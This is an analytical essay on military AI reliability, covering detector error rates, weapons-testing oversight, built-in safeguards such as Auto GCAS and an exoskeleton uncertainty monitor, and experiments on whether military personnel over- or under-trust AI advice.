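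A modest change in conditions can make alerts much less reliable when hostile objects are rare. Suppose the launcher detector moves to new terrain and its false-alarm rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. With 20 hostile objects in 1,000, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 28 to 16 per cent, but an officer still using the old card would not know this.

Enemies make matters worse because they change conditions on purpose. If they learn that a detector misses launchers under netting, they will cover their launchers with netting. The list of known failures that an operator most needs would therefore also be especially useful to an enemy. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon took 25 years of unclassified weapons-test reports off its public website in July 2026, saying that adversaries could use AI to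 combine them into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Authorised personnel with a military access card can still get the reports, so the removal mainly affects outsiders who want to check the Pentagon's claims.

None of this refutes the view, which supports reliance only where the error rates are known. Human analysts also do worse in unfamiliar terrain. But the objection narrows the view a great deal, because operators must be able to tell when they have left the tested conditions. They can see fog or snow but are much less likely to notice a new camera setting that makes the model less accurate, so they may need software that detects unfamiliar input.

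### How much testing there has been

Establishing a system's error rate for the conditions in which it will be used can take many trials. If a detector makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials under one set of conditions, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate under those conditions is below about 1 per cent. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three kinds of camouflage make 60 combinations, and testing each as thoroughly would take 18,000 trials. Testers can reduce this number by assuming that similar conditions give similar results, but that assumption may not hold for a learned model. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026), which covers testing during development, says that complex operating environments require repeated rounds of evaluation.

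The public evidence on Maven is thin and discouraging. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that in 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. These are the latest public figures, and they predate the war with Iran, so the software may have improved a great deal since. They are also overall accuracy figures that do not separate misses from false alarms, so an officer could not use them to work out how likely an alert is to be correct.

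The case for relying on tested performance is weaker for large language models. The Pentagon's testing manual excludes generative AI until suitable procedures mature. Yet according to a War on the Rocks article, the January 2026 AI strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and it created a board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The article also says the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks. Even honestly reported benchmark results may reveal little about how well a model handles intercepted messages or drone video of a particular valley.

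The Pentagon's independent test office has shrunk as well. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and it had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but did not identify a case where this had happened.

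Hegseth has argued for accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in combat. This argument deserves some weight, because a unit under attack by drones may be safer with a partly tested defence than with none. His counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 applies this reasoning to approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must use existing test results from another service to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he later issued a corrected version, so details may differ.

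Reusing test results saves time and is reasonable when conditions match, but the same threat can appear in very different conditions. A detector that picks out small drones over a desert base may do much worse over a harbour full of gulls. Under the memo, a delivered system also counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires training.

### The argument from practical judgment

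Even when an officer has good figures on a system's performance, someone must still decide whether to switch it on, where, and for how long. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that these decisions depend on the character and experience of the person making them. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for when no rule settles it.

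They start from the premise that commanders should not use an opaque system by default. Judgment is limited, and tiredness and overload use it up. A commander should turn to an opaque system only if she expects to run out of judgment before she has made all the important decisions, and only after checking whether her staff or a more predictable program could take the work. In their example, a commander can manage the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might then let a system intercept incoming missiles by itself and keep other targeting decisions for herself.

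Wood and Rebera also think that people can understand a system without seeing inside it. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns to read small signs of what the animal is about to do. An operator who has worked with a detector for months may likewise sense when it is near the limit of its ability. They recommend that a superior take the decision away from officers who lack the necessary judgment. They accept that technical tests and institutional rules are still necessary, and treat judgment as an additional safeguard.

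The argument adds most when the machine makes no error. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an enemy combatant who is bathing or sunning himself. A detector may classify him correctly, and he may be a lawful target, but an officer might still decide not to kill him, and no error rate covers that choice. Judgment also supplies what the cost formula leaves open, such as how bad a false strike would be and whether the present valley is enough like the tested one.

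The weak point of Wood and Rebera's proposal is that it relies on commanders to assess their own fatigue, which tired people often judge poorly. Wood and Rebera advise commanders to delay using opaque systems while fatigued, if they can, but also say they should use one when their judgment would otherwise run out. This advice is consistent only if commanders decide early, while they are still fresh. To guard against losing skills, Wood and Rebera add that people who delegate tasks should end the day with almost no judgment left, or else they have delegated too much. That would leave nobody fit to deal with a system that goes wrong in the last hour.

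The comparison with animal handlers also has limits. A handler sees the same dog every day and soon learns when it was wrong. An officer may never find out whether a distant strike hit the right people, and so may become more confident in their intuition about the system without it becoming more accurate. An update can also suddenly replace the model the officer is used to.

Armed forces could test how useful this kind of judgment is by showing experienced and new operators the same set of alerts, some of them deliberately wrong, and comparing which ones each group rejects. If the experienced operators reject more of the wrong alerts without also rejecting more of the right ones, they have learned something about the system that is not in its model card.

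## The view that safeguards should be built in and run by machine

Even operators with good figures and long practice may not have time to use them. Some writers, many of them control engineers, would therefore focus mostly on limits that a machine enforces by itself. People choose and test the limits in advance and decide when to switch the system on. A program then keeps the system within them, whether or not anyone is watching.

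### Settling the balance before anyone fires

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argued for built-in, machine-run safeguards in military AI in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop in traffic management, where people can see errors and reverse them. In combat, time is short and nobody can undo a strike, so he considers a last-minute override the least reliable way to correct a badly designed system.

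Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The van may carry explosives or a family. The soldiers would judge it by how it moves, the time of day and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

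Anyone who judges whether such vans carry bombs will sometimes miss a bomb and sometimes kill civilians, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro wants doctrine and rules of engagement to decide how to weigh the two errors before deployment. If wrongly killing civilians counts as nine times as bad as missing a bomb, the ratio used earlier, the system would always hold fire when the probability of a bomb was below 90 per cent, while a platoon that had lost a friend that morning might fire anyway.

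Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as firing far more often than in trials, and would step in if they saw them. Responsibility would extend to engineers and procurement officers. Military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence, and Santoro would apply the same distinction to an engineer who ignored a known fault.

The argument is stronger on consistency than on unforeseen situations. Santoro says that a situation too new for a well-trained model is probably too new for a tired soldier as well. But a soldier baffled by the van can hold fire and radio for help, whereas a model with no means of detecting unfamiliar input produces an answer anyway. Davidovic also wants limits that no language-model agent can reinterpret, so she and Santoro disagree mostly about which judgments engineers can turn into limits.

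### Preset limits in air defence

Air defence is the oldest military example. The crews of Patriot and Aegis control the automatic mode largely through conditions they set beforehand, such as a sector of sky, a range of speeds and heights, or a type of flight path. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or seek further input from an operator.

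Suppose a battery may fire automatically only at objects that descend towards the base at more than 600 metres per second. Many ballistic missiles descend that fast, but an airliner cruises at about 250 and cannot. The limit protects the airliner even if nobody in the crew recognises it. But many cruise missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner. If the commander lowers the limit to 200 to stop them, speed no longer distinguishes the missiles from airliners, and the crew needs other evidence.

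Preset limits work best when dangerous and harmless objects differ in something a sensor can measure. The limits can also be wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### How a fighter avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots crash undamaged aircraft because they pass out in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

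The software is a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches a running system and limits it or switches it off when it breaches a set condition. Here the monitor watches a human pilot, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the same design can supervise a neural network. An unproven controller operates the system, and a simpler program overrides it when necessary.

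Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. The software performs the manoeuvre only when the path would touch the margin, and it returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

The monitor has to look ahead because a system can be doomed before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car approaching a wall. If the brakes slow the car by a metres per second each second, and the wall is d metres away, the highest safe speed is

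v = √(2ad)

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared can stop within 20 metres if it is travelling at no more than about 18 metres per second. At 25 metres per second, a crash is already inevitable, even though the car has not hit anything yet. A monitor must therefore intervene while its intervention can still prevent the harm.

An automatic recovery system also must not act too early. Engineers call an unnecessary or premature intervention a "nuisance", and *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that nuisances disrupt the pilot's work and trust in the system. To find the right moment, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. If the system intervenes within that limit, an alert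 pilot would already have acted.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The software stays inactive during landing and refuelling. It also stays inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it pull an inverted aircraft into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

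A rescue in May 2016 illustrates Santoro's point about last-minute intervention. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor understood what was happening and shouted over the radio three times for him to recover, but could not move the controls. The software acted at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

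### The record and the pilots' trust

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an older count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The counts probably come from different dates, and the total may have risen since.

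Before the system existed, the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, according to an official quoted by DefenceTalk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force adopted the system.

These are good results, although counting rescues leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but that figure is not a measured fall in the crash rate. Measuring the fall would require comparing crashes per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system.

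Other air forces want Auto GCAS. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reports that Israel's Defence Ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for its F-16s. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028. Taiwan lost an F-16V and its pilot in January 2026. Its air force thinks a computer failure could have caused the crash. If so, Auto GCAS might not have helped, because it stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed.

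Pilots generally trust the system. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises long-term field research in which most pilots had no concerns about trusting it, though some situations might call for more training. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons for this trust: the system uses the recovery pilots learn in training, it has an off switch, and test pilots trusted it more once they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. But one pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

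These findings support built-in safeguards like Auto GCAS, which rarely intervenes and always uses the same manoeuvre, for a reason the pilot can grasp at once. Pilots might have less trust in a learned monitor that intervenes often and for no obvious reason.

Newer monitors intervene more gently. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the pilot's command with a safe one as the aircraft nears a limit. In simple form, the aircraft receives

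u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × safe command

where λ rises from 0, which leaves the pilot in full control, to 1. If the pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second, the safe command is no roll and λ is 0.25, the aircraft rolls at 45. The researchers tried this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The method could also supervise an AI pilot, but a human flew in these tests.

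This type of monitor checks where the aircraft is going, so engineers do not have to verify it again each time someone changes the controller. Error rates found by testing, by contrast, must be measured again after each change. But the monitor's protection depends on its own calculations, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the mathematical model. They also advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would do, because a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattack.

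### A monitor for an ankle exoskeleton

An F-16 can carry a map of the ground, but nobody can list every movement a person might make in powered boots. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a monitor that checks whether the current movement resembles those in its training data, and the boots stop assisting if it does not.

The researchers trained seven neural networks of the same design on data from nine people, who walked and jogged on a treadmill in Dephy boots. Each network estimates the gait phase of each leg using the last second of readings from the sensors in both boots. The sensors record acceleration, rotation, ankle angle and ankle speed.

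More exactly, it estimates the sine of the phase, which varies smoothly between −1 and 1, while the phase itself jumps from 1 back to 0 when the heel strikes. If two networks estimated the phase at 0.99 and 0.01, the numbers would be far apart even though they describe nearly the same point in the stride. The sines of those phases are close, at about −0.06 and 0.06.

Training pushes all seven networks towards the same correct answer for walking and jogging. Nothing makes them agree about a movement they have never met, so their estimates usually spread out. The monitor measures the spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. With invented estimates for one leg:

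| Movement | Seven estimates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | about 0.0001 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | about 0.13 |

In the unfamiliar case, the squared distances are 0.36, 0.09, 0, 0, 0, 0.09 and 0.36. They add up to 0.90, and dividing by seven gives 0.13. The monitor then averages the variances for the left-leg estimates (l) and the right-leg estimates (r):

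Ψ = (Var(l₁, …, l₇) + Var(r₁, …, r₇)) / 2

A separate controller sets the boots' torque while the score Ψ stays below a threshold. If the other leg's variance were 0.11, Ψ would be 0.12. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.01, the boots would stop assisting.

The real threshold is the value that 99.5 per cent of the scores on the training data fell below. Setting it this way requires no examples of unfamiliar movement, which nobody could collect in full. The monitor uses the median score from the last half second so that one odd reading doesn't switch the boots off.

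The researchers compared this design with three alternatives on recordings from three other people. They scored each design with the J-statistic, which is the percentage of familiar movement the monitor classifies correctly plus the percentage of unfamiliar movement it classifies correctly, minus 100. Random guessing scores about 0 and perfect classification scores 100. The seven gait-phase networks scored 92.3.

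Seven networks that predicted an artificial quantity, calculated from correlations between the sensors, scored 70.9. They would have scored 89.5 with a threshold chosen after the test, so the threshold accounted for much of the shortfall. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it, scored 58.5. Standing still is easy to rebuild, so poor rebuilding was not the reliable sign of unfamiliar movement that the researchers had expected. They had to judge unfamiliarity from the compressed data instead, which worked less well on new people. A generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to tell real data from another's imitations, scored 63.0. It classed jogging as unfamiliar even though the training data contained plenty of it.

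### What happened outdoors

Three new users then wore the boots on a course around a university campus. They climbed stairs and ramps, stepped off kerbs, picked things up, sat on a bench, did squats and jogged. Three outside observers watched the video and marked when each person was walking or jogging, the activities that counted as familiar.

The monitor's F1 score was 89.3. This combines precision, which was 88.6 per cent, and recall, which was 90.1:

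F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both figures are high, but it does not show which kind of mistake the monitor made. The difference matters because boots that switch off while someone walks stop helping, while boots that push as someone steps over an obstacle could trip them.

The paper describes recall as the share of unfamiliar movement that the monitor caught, but its other results do not fit that definition. The monitor often mistook stairs, which counted as unfamiliar, for walking, so leaving out the stairs should have raised recall. Recall instead stayed at 90.1 per cent while precision rose, which makes sense if both figures refer to familiar movement.

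On this reading, the boots were on for about 90 per cent of the time people walked or jogged. The J-statistic outdoors was 74.4, which implies that the monitor correctly switched the boots off for 84.3 per cent of the unfamiliar movement and left them on for the other 16 per cent or so. On the paper's own description, the two error rates would be swapped.

The monitor was less accurate on stairs than in any other activity, at 71.1 per cent. The steps on the course were low and deep, each 15 centimetres high and 41 deep, so they may have resembled a ramp. On a separate flight of ordinary stairs, accuracy was 88.9 per cent. The monitor was right only 65.5 per cent of the time within half a second of a change between familiar and unfamiliar movement.

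Delay explains part of this. The researchers estimate that taking the median adds a quarter of a second, and after the movement changes, the last second of readings still contains some of the old movement. A quarter of a second is nearly a quarter of a 1.1-second stride, long enough for a wrong push to begin before the monitor can prevent it.

The monitor did much better with movements very unlike walking, including jumping and hanging with the feet off the ground. This is encouraging because a push while the foot is in the air may be especially dangerous. But a test of three people on one course is too small to establish an error rate for soldiers on rough ground.

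### Torque limits, emergency stops and safety standards

A torque limit is much simpler. If the controller requests a torque τ and the designer has set a maximum τ_max, the boot delivers

τ_delivered = max(−τ_max, min(τ_max, τ))

If an exoskeleton's torque is limited to 25 newton-metres, a faulty request for 40 from its learned controller produces only 25. Engineers can test this limit without understanding the controller. However, a push of 20 newton-metres is within the limit and may still come at the wrong moment, so the limit reduces the harm from a bad push but does not eliminate it.

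Designers can also restrict how an exoskeleton switches between modes. *A novel gesture interaction control method for rehabilitation lower extremity exoskeleton* (Qiu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes an exoskeleton whose users choose movements with hand signals that a camera reads. A finite state machine, which lists the modes and the permitted changes between them, controls the transitions. It could, for instance, prevent the exoskeleton from going straight from sitting to climbing stairs. This precaution is sensible because the exoskeleton carried out the intended movement only 94.11 per cent of the time.

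An emergency stop lets the wearer or a bystander cut the exoskeleton's power, but only after one of them notices a problem. Qiu and colleagues' system took 0.615 seconds on average to respond to a gesture, more than half of a 1.1-second stride. A button may be quicker, but the wearer still has to react and reach it. An emergency stop can therefore prevent a second bad push more easily than the first.

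Safety standards cover such measures in general terms, and none of the main ones exactly fits a soldier's exoskeleton. ISO 13482 is an international standard for personal care robots, including wearable assistance devices. Its 2014 edition requires makers to assess hazards and provide safe ways to stop the robot, but it excludes medical and military robots. ISO has been revising the standard, so its scope may change.

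The US Food and Drug Administration has rules for powered leg exoskeletons used medically by people with paralysed or weakened limbs. Makers must test durability, software and safeguards, verify any manual override, and provide training. The rules do not cover a boot that helps a healthy soldier carry a rucksack.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, can apply to such a boot. Under it, engineers should first try to design out a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally training and procedures. This ranking favours built-in safeguards but still leaves a use for training. None of these standards sets a maximum torque for an ankle or requires a monitor for unfamiliar movement, so an army would have to write those requirements itself.

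### When the monitor is wrong

All seven networks can make the same error because they share a design and training data. Suppose the true sine of the gait phase is −0.5 and every network estimates 0.5. The variance is zero, so the monitor classifies the movement as completely familiar. The low stairs were probably a mild case of this. Tourk and colleagues expect such errors to do less harm when the movement is close to walking, since the assistance may still be useful. A different type of sensor, such as one that measures the shape of the ground, would be a better check than adding another network.

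The outdoor results also weaken Santoro's case for settling the balance of errors in advance. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 0.5 per cent of familiar movement as unfamiliar. If recall refers to familiar movement, the monitor flagged nearly 10 per cent outdoors, and nearly 8 per cent when the researchers left out the changes between activities. They had fixed the balance at the design stage, but it shifted with new people in a new place. The balance could also shift in a targeting system, so someone would have to measure the errors again after deployment.

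Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Engineers usually answer by making the monitor simple enough to prove correct or test very thoroughly. Auto GCAS comes close to this, because an engineer can compare a predicted path with a map. The ankle monitor does not, because its score comes from seven learned models and a high score does not show which part of the movement was strange. Replacing Auto GCAS's standard recovery with one that software learned by trial and error might save more aircraft, but it could also lose the predictability that helped pilots trust the system.

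A monitor whose reasoning people cannot inspect may still be worth having, but the case for it, as for any such system, depends on its tested error rates.

### Whether off is safe

Many safeguards are based on the assumption that a system does no harm once it is off. This is roughly true of Tourk and colleagues' boots, since the motors release the ankle and the wearer walks on with some extra weight on each foot. But the help may still stop at a bad moment, such as when the wearer is relying on it halfway down a flight of stairs. The researchers recommend changing the torque gradually when the wearer switches between familiar and unfamiliar movements. But a wrong push then also fades gradually, so a sudden cut is probably better when the foot is in the air.

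A device that holds the wearer up is more dangerous to switch off. If a powered knee goes limp on the stairs, the leg may buckle, and if it locks, the wearer may be unable to take the next step. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem in vehicles. An aeroplane in flight can't stop somewhere safe as a car can, so its backup plan may be to circle. A knee exoskeleton might similarly keep supporting the leg until the other foot is firmly on the ground.

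Being off during an attack may be the worst outcome for an air defence battery. If a monitor shut the battery down whenever radar tracks looked unfamiliar, an enemy could use decoys that produce strange tracks to disable the battery. It would be safer for the monitor to alert the crew and restrict automatic fire to objects that could only be missiles.

Targeting software seems easier to turn off if enough staff remain to go back to slower methods, but the 18th Airborne Corps's cell of roughly 20 people could not take over the full load by hand. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because pilots fly the aircraft themselves until the last moment, so a pilot without it is in the same position as every F-16 pilot before 2014.

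Soldiers with exoskeletons could lose their fallback in the same way if commanders gave them loads they could carry only with the power on. Before setting the load, an army could have soldiers walk the route, stairs included, with the device switched off.

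## Whether military users trust machine advice too much or too little

The few experiments on military users give little support to the common criticism of military AI that officers will approve whatever it recommends. In one, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. In another, Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from people. In a third, AI labels on a video did not measurably change whether Australian officer cadets fired. However, none of the experiments took place in a working headquarters under orders to strike quickly, and in two of them the AI was wrong about half the time.

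An experiment can show whether people trust a machine too much or too little only if it measures their responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five images with no time limit and immediate feedback, then classified ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five of these were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

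After answering, a cadet usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change the answer. In about one trial in nine, the cadet received no advice and could not change the answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. The researchers randomised the type of adviser, this description and whether the advice was right.

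Kahn and colleagues took their comparison group from an earlier experiment with the same task, whose results Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn had tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and found that people with a little knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than people who knew a lot. The comparison group was the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

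The test for automation bias used only the easier images, where participants could see enough to check the AI's answer themselves. Anyone who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice had given up a correct answer that the image supported.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the person switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
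| Adjusted rate, counting only trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials classed as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the simple ones because they leave out the trials in which the AI was right. Nobody could follow wrong advice in those trials, but the simple rates still include them in the totals of 516 and 1,592. If the advice was wrong in half of the cadets' 516 trials, they followed wrong advice in 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent. This is close to the statistical model's 8.3 per cent, which is adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The adjusted rate is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often an officer would follow a wrong recommendation.

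The cadets' advantage is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, compared with 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so a few more or fewer would have changed their rate noticeably.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more discerning, which is plausible but only partly supported by their results. On a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.41 and the civilians 0.25. But in the statistical model, neither this measure nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being at West Point did predict this, but the cadets differed from the civilians in so many ways that something other than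 training could be the cause.

One difference is skill at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, where guessing would give 50. A person who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice, especially from a system described as extensively tested. Some of the civilians' errors may therefore have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly. The model adjusts for the practice score, but a score out of five is a crude measure of ability.

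The groups also took the test at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that most ordinary people's understanding of AI has changed little since 2022, and that recognising aircraft does not depend on that understanding. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the statistical model does not adjust for nationality. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

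General trust in AI does little to explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, since the cadets scored slightly higher on it (0.61 against 0.59). They were more enthusiastic about AI's possible benefits but less inclined to think AI was more accurate than people.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was than to whether it was human. That would suggest calibrated trust. But the rates at which people changed their answers differ between the paper's table and its text, so other researchers need to confirm this result.

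Participants probably also relied less on the AI because they all gave an answer before seeing its advice, and the survey then reminded them of that answer. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box first and has no earlier judgment to defend. The experiment also could not measure how often analysts would make errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that the software had failed to mark, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

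### Did both groups reject good advice?

According to the paper, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably includes many trials in which participants rejected nothing. If it were accurate, algorithm aversion would be a much bigger problem than automation bias, and West Point would have done nothing to reduce it.

Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Their totals suggest that they counted all the easier trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets saw five easier images, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such trials is

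236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The paper's total is 516. Restricting the count to trials in which the AI disagreed with the cadet should have made it much smaller.

The paper defines following advice as switching to it. If a cadet correctly answers "enemy", the AI also says "enemy", and the cadet keeps the answer, this definition would count the trial as a rejection of correct advice.

Most of the 229 supposed rejections were probably cases in which the AI agreed with the cadets' first answers. If the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' trials, the supposed rejections make up 89 per cent of them. But if the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, the correct advice agreed with them in about 199 of the 258, which leaves only about 30 real rejections. The figure of 30 is not reliable, because the cadets may have been less accurate against the clock.

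The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. A better measure would be how often people kept their first answer when it was wrong and the AI was right.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion.

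In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detailed information, and they found no evidence of automation bias. The University of Haifa's earlier project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, leaves open whether personnel would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and accountability.

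The study has clear advantages over the aircraft task because its participants served in a military that uses such systems and had to decide whether to approve a strike. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to software just because it is software. However, neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the preference for human intelligence, and a gap of two percentage points would matter much less in practice than one of 20.

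The study also measured approval rather than accuracy. Suppose officers approve 95 of 100 strikes recommended by human analysts and 90 of 100 recommended by software. They are warier of the software but still approve most of what it recommends. Comparing the two rates cannot show whether either is too high.

Greater caution about software may also be correct. An officer who knew that Maven had identified objects less accurately than human analysts in the 2024 evaluations would be right to give its recommendations less weight. To show algorithm aversion as this literature usually defines it, the researchers would need to establish that the software's advice was at least as good as the analysts' and that participants had reason to believe this.

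When many civilians could die, officers may also have wanted a human source because a person can explain the intelligence and answer for it later. They might want this even if they thought the software equally accurate. Their preference would then be about responsibility, and better accuracy figures alone might not change it.

### Australian cadets who mostly ignored the labels

In the Australian experiments, participants had to decide whether to fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner who had to protect friendly soldiers by controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. In each video of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The rules allowed the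 trainee to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, which in these videos meant shooting a person who produced a weapon and sparing one who produced a camera or phone.

Each trainee watched 12 videos, some with correct labels, some with incorrect labels and some with none. The labels imitated the output of Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and labels objects. They made no difference to the decisions of the first 54 trainees, who saw clear videos. The researchers then darkened and blurred the videos and tested 27 new trainees, whom they expected to need more help.

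Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. The object the stranger held mattered far more, especially in the videos with an unusually shaped camera. Using their model, the researchers estimated that when the pictures were clear, the clothing was military and the label was incorrect, trainees made the right decision 94 per cent of the time if the stranger had a rifle and 32 per cent of the time if the stranger had the camera. A correct label did not improve either figure in the clear videos. The trainees apparently shot at most of the people with cameras, even when a label should have warned them.

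Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, in the clear videos, trainees chose correctly 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire, but 68.9 per cent when they should have shot. These figures conflict with the model. They make sense if 96.1 per cent is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9 per cent the share of shots that were right. On that reading, which also fits the graph's caption, nearly a third of the shots were at people without weapons, so the trainees were too ready to shoot despite the labels.

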